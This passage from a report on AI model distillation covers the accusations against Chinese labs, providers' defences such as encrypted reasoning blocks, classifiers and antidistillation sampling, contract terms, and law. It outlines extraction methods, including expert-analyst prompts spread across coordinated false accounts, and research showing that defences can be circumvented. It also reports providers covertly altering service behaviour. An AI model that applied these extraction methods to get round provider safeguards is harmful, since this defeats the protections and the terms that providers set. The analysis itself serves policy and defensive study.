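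An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had done similar work, using American models' answers to train small, specialised models that can run locally (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

The documents show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and publish papers about it, but the projects are modest. One with 10,750 training examples is smaller than the project planned for the shop and involves no network of false accounts. The documents are therefore better evidence that distillation is common in China than that the country's leading models depend on it. The government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

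Chinese officials replied to the accusations at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to an American official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The reply is right about distillation itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, the US agencies call it useful, and Google and AWS sell it as a service. But the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and forbidden uses of the answers, and the widespread use of distillation doesn't justify either.

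Informed people also disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters, in the AsiaOne report, that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". That claim is easier to defend than the agencies' "core", because it requires only that distillation speeds up companies that are already competent.

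### Hiding the reasoning

Providers concentrate on protecting reasoning traces, because a student model can learn from them how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic usually show users only a summary of the reasoning.

Summaries may give little protection against a distiller who trains the student further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two Llama models, one trained on a teacher's full reasoning and the other on reasoning reconstructed from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two performed similarly. The reconstruction only has to be good enough for the student to improve through its own practice, even if it differs from what the teacher wrote.

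OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, even after reinforcement learning, students trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security did better than students trained on summaries. That reinforcement learning was "lightweight", however. The two findings are compatible if hidden reasoning mostly reduces the practice a student needs. A distiller with plenty of computing power could then make up for the missing traces with more practice, but this would be harder for one short of chips, as many Chinese companies are.

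Hidden reasoning also has to stay hidden when an application returns it. In a long conversation, Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue its work, but it carries nothing over between calls. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the provider handles this:

1. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the application with the answer, as a "thinking block".
2. The application sends the block back with the customer's next message, without being able to read it.
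3. Anthropic's software checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block.
4. If anything has changed, the request fails with an error. The developer can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

The check prevents a known way of extracting the reasoning. It applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On several other models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. On some models, a reasoning block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account. OpenAI's software similarly drops earlier reasoning if somebody edits the messages before it.

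Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new defences cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same estimate. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

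Anthropic's figure covers real distillers, but only the extraction that Anthropic recognises, so an unnoticed campaign would make the defences look better than they are. OpenAI's figure comes from a known number of attempts by its testers, but real attackers may find methods that the testers didn't try. A cut of 90 to 99 percent would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, and the upper figure is close to the February total for three companies.

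### Classifiers, bans and charges

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a layered defence of model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns, and enforcement. A classifier can check single requests for attempts to make a model write out its hidden reasoning, but most other requests in a campaign look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user prompts the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The purpose becomes clear only when variations of this prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

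When investigators find a campaign, the provider can ban its accounts, but the resellers open new ones. Providers have therefore tightened identity checks for the accounts that distillers most often abuse, such as education and start-up accounts. They also share technical evidence with each other and with cloud companies, because one campaign may use several providers.

A provider can also charge for requests that it blocks. To see why this matters, let c be the cost of an attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. If every attempt costs money, each success costs

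c / p

on average. At four cents an attempt, OpenAI's reported fall from 54.0 to 0.2 percent would raise the cost of one extracted trace from about $0.07 to $20. If blocked attempts were free, it would stay at $0.04, and the distiller would lose only time and accounts.

### Answers that spoil the training

Other defences let the distiller have an answer but make it less useful for training. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examine one of the best-known methods, antidistillation sampling. It changes how the teacher picks each token:

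adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to a student

A small stand-in model estimates how much a token would worsen a student trained on it. When two tokens suit the answer about equally well, the teacher becomes more likely to write the one that would harm the student more. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect, and when λ is zero the teacher writes normally.

The method also makes the teacher less accurate. In the range that Libon and colleagues studied, it lowered students' accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. A loss of that size would take the shop's large model from 90 percent right answers to 72 percent, adding 180,000 wrong answers a month, so a provider couldn't use the method on all its customers.

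Accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage either. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the method can make a teacher switch languages in the middle of its reasoning on an English question while still reaching the right answer. Someone who reads only the answer wouldn't notice, but the reasoning becomes less useful to anyone who wants to check it.

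*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets the teacher reason normally and rewrites the trace afterwards, because earlier defences had degraded the teacher itself. Rewriting can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student picks up and the provider can later test for. A reliable watermark would provide evidence that a company trained on the answers, which traffic data can't show.

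Libon and colleagues warn that tests of such defences usually assume a weak attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They propose that every test state how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the provider's interface allows. The limits on requests and questions are separate because good new questions are expensive, while repeating an old one costs only another call.

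Researchers repeated the original evaluation of antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school mathematics problems, with the same models and training settings. Cleaning up the collected answers before training raised the student model's accuracy well above the published result, without extra requests or any knowledge of the defence. They concluded that small, realistic changes to the assumptions about the attacker can reverse the conclusion about whether the defence works.

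Security researchers have often seen defences pass tests against fixed attacks and then fail against attackers who adapt. Libon and colleagues argue that a false sense of security about distillation defences could also mislead lawmakers, and that an overrated defence may do more harm than none if it displaces better ones. The same caution applies to the 0.2 percent success rate that OpenAI reports, which covers only the attacks in the test.

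### What honest customers pay

Checks on returned reasoning can break honest applications. Anthropic names three common practices that may now cause errors: summarising earlier turns to shorten the prompt, inserting reminders into the history, and changing the tools during a conversation. Letting Anthropic remove the affected reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase output, because Claude may have to redo the reasoning. Repeating 2,000 tokens of it costs $0.08 on Fable 5.2.

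An application that already keeps the start of its prompts unchanged for prefix caching will have less to fix. The shop's single-question requests contain no earlier reasoning, so the check doesn't affect them. In a longer conversation, the rules make it harder to delete private information. Anthropic tells developers who remove personal data from a conversation's history to also remove every thinking block after the data first appears, so Claude loses that reasoning. The encryption also helps protect privacy, because anyone who obtains a leaked transcript can't read the reasoning in it.

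O'Shei argues that providers shouldn't hide reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A person who can't read it may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable. A summary can also reveal an obvious problem, such as a plan to delete the wrong files, but it may leave the problem out. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that can take harmful actions, and weak for assistants that only answer questions about products.

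Classifiers will sometimes block innocent requests. The shop sends a million similar prompts a month on a narrow range of topics, so its traffic shows two of the signs of distillation that Anthropic lists: high volume in a few areas and repetitive structure. It lacks the third, content that is especially valuable for training, and it comes from one account instead of hundreds. A company that tests many models on programming tasks would look more suspicious. The shop would too if it collected 50,000 answers for its student model, so it should arrange this with the provider first.

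If a classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand of the shop's requests and the provider still charged for the input, the shop would pay $7.50 a month for the blocked requests, but having staff answer those 1,000 customers at $0.50 each would cost $500.

A visible block at least tells the customer that something is wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter" responses to suspected distillers so that the campaigns yield less. A distiller who gets an error can switch accounts, but one who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for useless data.

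Many honest customers could be wrongly suspected and get the worse answers too. If one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, a detector that catches 90 percent of distillers but also flags 0.5 percent of honest accounts would flag 900 distillers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones in every million. Roughly 85 percent of the accounts with altered answers would then be innocent. A provider can lower this share by requiring several kinds of evidence before altering answers, but it will then miss more distillers.

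The shop would have little chance of noticing, because its weekly check of 1,000 answers detects a fall from 90 to 88 percent in only about one week in seven. Even then, the staff would probably blame a model update or a change in customers' questions, so they wouldn't know to appeal. The distillers may be more likely to notice, since the agencies themselves report that these companies have sophisticated systems for checking whether answers have been tampered with. Subtly altering answers could therefore harm honest customers more reliably than it harms distillers.

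Providers have already used hidden measures. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Anthropic's coding tool showing that the company's service silently added fake tool definitions to the tool's sessions. Anthropic also secretly limited Fable 5 on some requests about AI development, and then had to apologise and make the safeguard visible. Providers have at least as much reason to tell customers when they change the content of an answer, particularly if the customer uses it for medical advice or to secure a computer system. A provider that blocked the request and offered an appeal would lose some of its advantage over distillers, but innocent customers wouldn't end up relying on a deliberately worsened answer.

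### Does copying discourage investment?

Providers give two reasons for defending against unauthorised distillation. One is safety, since a student model may lack its teacher's safeguards, though this depends on the student's starting model and training data. The other is commercial. Ma and colleagues describe this as a matter of fairness, since distillers take advantage of the effort and money that others spent on frontier models.

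The economic argument against unauthorised distillation is that it discourages investment in new models. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model and recovers it by charging more than the model costs to run. A distiller avoids much of the fixed cost, so it can charge less and force the developer's price down. If developers expect this, they will invest less, and eventually there will be less to distil.

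The time before a competitor catches up is what matters. If F is the cost of developing a model and m the monthly profit it earns until a comparable, cheaper model appears, the developer needs a lead of at least

F / m

months. A model that costs $1 billion and earns $150 million a month needs a lead of about seven months. If distillation shortens the lead from ten months to five, a $500 million gain becomes a $250 million loss. The answers themselves are cheap by comparison. At the example's four cents each, 16 million exchanges cost $640,000 and 151 million cost about $6 million, although the distiller also has to pay for training.

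How far this applies depends on how much distillation shortens frontier developers' lead, and nobody has published a good measurement of that. Companies can also catch up by hiring, reading research and developing their own ideas. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its developer has. Frontier developers kept releasing models throughout 2026 while the alleged campaigns were running, so the incentive to invest hasn't disappeared, though it may be weaker than it would otherwise have been.

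Critics also question whether the providers can complain of unfairness, because they trained their own models on vast amounts of text by people who never agreed to its use. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, which would also apply to authors.

Cheaper competing models also benefit buyers. The shop's savings from routing and distillation depend on good, inexpensive small models, and Chinese open-weight models help push prices down. LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore argues that policy should focus on illegitimate access to models, and warns that badly aimed rules could harm Americans and the open, competitive US market. That approach would allow action against networks of false accounts without treating all training on a model's answers as theft.

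Some distillers share the worry about investment. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

The new defences may help show how large that dependence is. If distillation is the core of Chinese labs' strategy and the providers really have cut it by 90 percent or more, those labs' next models should fall further behind. If those models keep pace, either the defences block less distillation than the providers believe or the labs needed the answers less than the agencies thought. But the US government tightened its chip restrictions in the same months, so a slowdown alone wouldn't show which measure had caused it.

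## Contracts and laws on reusing model outputs

The terms that the accused companies allegedly broke also matter to the shop, which caches a model's answers and plans to train a student model on 50,000 of them. Distillation is not illegal in itself. What a deployer may do with a model's answers depends mainly on its contract with the provider.

### What the terms allow

The table compares three providers' terms with an open-weight licence.

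| Use of the answers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API | DeepSeek V4, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with strict limits for answers based on Google Search or Maps | Allowed |
| Training an internal classifier | Allowed | Allowed if it doesn't compete | Allowed if it doesn't compete | Allowed |
| Training a competing model | Forbidden | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden | Allowed |
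| Passing them on to users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but search-based answers only to the user who asked | Allowed |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on March 23, 2026. The OpenAI column describes the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, but ConductAtlas (2026) dates the current version to January 1, 2026, so deployers should check which version their contract uses.

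None of the three providers has a general ban on storing answers. OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in the answers to the customer, and Google doesn't claim ownership of them.

DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if copies keep the licence notice. The licence doesn't restrict what people do with the model's outputs, but it covers only the downloaded model. A deployer that calls DeepSeek's paid service has to follow that service's terms.

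Other open-weight licences are stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large products to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in twelve months. This requirement could affect a gateway, but not a retailer that doesn't sell access to models.

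### Three deployers

A support team can safely cache answers from all four, with one exception. Google forbids customers to cache answers that Gemini based on a Google search, apart from narrow uses such as showing a user their own chat history. A semantic cache for a web search assistant, like the ones described earlier, would therefore break Google's terms if it gave one user's search-based answer to another. Editing stored answers can also remove legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that an answer infringes copyright, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude answers that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic has similar exclusions.

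OpenAI explicitly permits companies to use its outputs to train models that mainly classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A company could therefore train a small model for its own use that sorts support tickets into refunds, deliveries and complaints. If it later sold the model to other companies, it would lose that exception and would have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI.

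Anthropic's position is less clear. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists content categorisation among the permitted uses. But the same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how a classifier is trained on Claude's labels, and requires written permission for training any model. The contract itself forbids only building competing products and models. A company training such a classifier would probably be within its rights, but an email from Anthropic confirming this would be worth having.

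A start-up that trains a general assistant on answers from any of the three providers clearly breaches that provider's terms unless it has permission. Anthropic also forbids customers from helping someone else do this, so a data company that collects Claude's answers for the start-up breaches Anthropic's terms too. The start-up could use DeepSeek V4 as its teacher model instead.

The shop's student model falls between the sorter and the general assistant. It answers only questions about shoes, but it writes free text, so OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't cover it. The shop doesn't sell the student but uses it to replace calls it would otherwise pay for, so whether the student "competes" is debatable. The shop should get written permission, use a provider's own distillation service or choose a teacher with a permissive licence. The teacher's answers cost only $2,000 of the project's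 $31,500, so saving money on them is a poor reason to accept legal doubt.

### What the law adds to a contract

A provider can suspend an account for a breach, but it may be able to recover only limited damages. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. For the shop, which pays $17,500 a month, the cap would be $210,000. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap, with an exception for wilful misconduct that might cover deliberate distillation. Courts may also refuse to apply such caps to fraud.

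A contract also binds only the parties to it. If the start-up bought a collection of answers from somebody else, it may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider would then need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract.

Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against a distiller. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Even if an answer did qualify, the provider has usually assigned its rights to the customer. Anthropic assigns them only to customers who comply with its terms, so a distiller might not receive them, but this doesn't help Anthropic if the answer has no copyright. A copyright claim would also be awkward for companies that, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims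 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, defend their own use of other people's text as fair use. The shop's own copyright claim would be weak too, so it probably couldn't stop a rival from copying its cached answers.

To win a trade secret claim under US law, a provider would have to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the provider took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the distiller obtained it by improper means. Using false accounts could count as improper means, because the law includes misrepresentation. Secrecy would be harder to show, because providers send their answers to millions of customers, and Anthropic's terms classify those answers as the customer's confidential information. Hidden reasoning traces are better candidates for trade secret protection, since providers encrypt or summarise them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's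 AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted answers can be trade secrets.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security considers it a more direct fit because the accused companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. It is a much weaker fit for ordinary customers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person entitled to access information doesn't break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A start-up that trains on answers from its own paid account has therefore probably breached a contract without committing this crime. A company that keeps opening false accounts after a ban is at greater risk of violating the Act.

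No court appears to have ruled on whether training a model on another model's answers is unlawful. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this in February 2026 but announced no lawsuits against them, according to Lichtenberg. Contract disputes may not settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most of them to private arbitration, which sets no precedent. Both companies can still ask a court to order a stop to the conduct.

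### Which models the safety laws cover

Whether a frontier AI law covers a model depends mostly on how much computing was used to train it, and distillation is a way to get capability with less computing.

| Law | Status | Treatment of distilled or modified models |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and doesn't mention distillation |
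| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The 2025 bill covered some distilled models, but amendments followed |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2, 2025 | Count computing spent on synthetic data; major modifications create a new provider |

California counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A student model trained with less computing than the law's threshold is not a frontier model under the law, however much it learned from one. A lightly modified copy of a frontier model can count as one, but the law's duties apply to developers that used computing above the threshold themselves.

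The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering a student of a frontier model if the student's computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so summaries of the 2025 bill are unreliable on how New York now treats distilled models. The shop's student, with a total project cost of $31,500, would fall outside both versions. The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

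Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The act's recitals include synthetic data generation in that total. A standard estimate puts the operations for training at

6 × active parameters × training tokens

and for generating text at 2 × active parameters × tokens. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion of them and trained on about 32 trillion tokens, which gives 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. If DeepSeek had also used the model to write 7 trillion tokens of training text, that alone would take the total past the EU's threshold. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data.

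Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the shop trains a student with 8 billion parameters on answers from V4-Pro, the training takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and generating the answers takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁹. The limit is more than 400 times their total, even for the smallest models normally counted as general-purpose under the guidelines.

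### Who reports an incident

The reporting duties in these laws fall on model developers, although the shop's cascade, student model and cache make it harder to say who is responsible for an answer. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving its model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline for large developers will be 72 hours.

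If a router sends a request to a frontier model that then causes such an incident, the model's developer must report it. A gateway or deployer has no such duty merely because it chose the model. The developer may not know what happened unless the deployer tells it, so the log described earlier matters here too. California also accepts reports from the public. If the shop's own student causes the harm, these laws don't require anyone to report it, because the student isn't a frontier model.

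Most harm from a shop's assistant would be too small to meet California's definition, which covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The cached advice to mix bleach and ammonia reached 37 customers and put one of them in medical care, which is serious for the shop but outside the definition. Consumer protection and product liability law may still apply.

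### Duties for stored answers

If stored questions and answers contain personal data about people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The shop is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic and Google process business customers' data under data processing agreements, but neither can manage a cache on the shop's server.

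The shop may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. If a customer makes a valid erasure request, the shop normally has a month to find and erase every cache entry and log record about that person. A false hit that shows one customer another's address is a data breach. The shop must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

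Deleting one customer's details from a student model is harder than deleting them from a cache, because the student's parameters don't hold them in a separate row that can be removed. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Removing names, addresses and order numbers before training is much easier than arguing later about whether the student still contains them.

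### Sanctions and procurement limits

US officials have threatened action against companies they accuse of unauthorised distillation. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", as Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If the government published those findings, they would be stronger evidence of distillation than traffic data.

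A commentator in Just Security proposes applying existing powers in three steps, starting with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. This is not government policy. The last column shows what each step would probably mean for a US deployer using one of these companies' models.

| Step | Measure | Effect on a US deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the companies on the Entity List, so that US exports to them need a licence that the government would normally refuse | Little direct effect, because the deployer receives a model and exports nothing |
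| 2 | Stop US cloud companies from selling them computing for training, and sanction the people and resellers involved | New models may arrive more slowly |
| 3 | Block the companies' property and ban dealings with them | Paying them would be illegal, and using models already downloaded could be legally risky |

In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to go further and make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms. Under such a law, the start-up with the general assistant could be prosecuted for what is now a contract dispute, and so could a company that misread Anthropic's contradictory guidance on ticket sorters.

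A House report published on November 20, 2026 concerns the use of Chinese open-weight models, whether or not their developers used distillation. The Republican chairs of two committees recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

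### Stricter rules or narrower ones

Just Security argues for stricter rules because a company that distils without permission gains a lot and risks almost nothing. Providers can ban accounts, but resellers replace them within hours. The gains may also reach the Chinese military, which has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. They may also weaken US limits on chip exports, because a company short of chips can learn from models that others trained on better chips. This is a good argument for deterring fraud with penalties, but it helps less in deciding how severe they should be, since Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign improves a model.

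Fedasiuk wants the government to punish industrial-scale fraud but not ban distillation itself. Any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a general ban would be unenforceable. It would also protect two or three frontier developers at the expense of everyone else who builds models. DeepSeek trained V4 partly by distilling its own specialist models into one, which doesn't involve copying an American company. A broad ban could prohibit this, along with much of the academic research on small models. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the extraction campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

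The two positions overlap, because Just Security also says that distillation is often legitimate and proposes sanctions against companies that allegedly used false accounts. Both would be hard to enforce abroad. Just Security says the US is unlikely to be able to enforce criminal charges against people in China, and reports that Chinese technology companies on the Entity List have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Sanctions would at least restrict access to things the US controls, such as payments and cloud services, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

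The disagreement is sharper over American companies' reliance on Chinese models. The House report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warns that removing such models later would take years. Supporters of limits see that as a reason to act early, before more companies depend on them. The same difficulty would make a ban harder on companies that already do. At AT&T, open-weight models from all countries handle 40 percent of employees' queries, and replacing any Chinese ones would mean new tests and possibly higher prices.

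A limit on federal contract work would cost far less than a general ban, and the government has a stronger claim to decide what its own suppliers use. The limit would still need a clear definition of a Chinese model. Wang's scheduling student, for example, began as one of Alibaba's Qwen models and learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. A definition based only on who developed the starting model would exclude that student but admit an American model trained on a Chinese teacher's answers.
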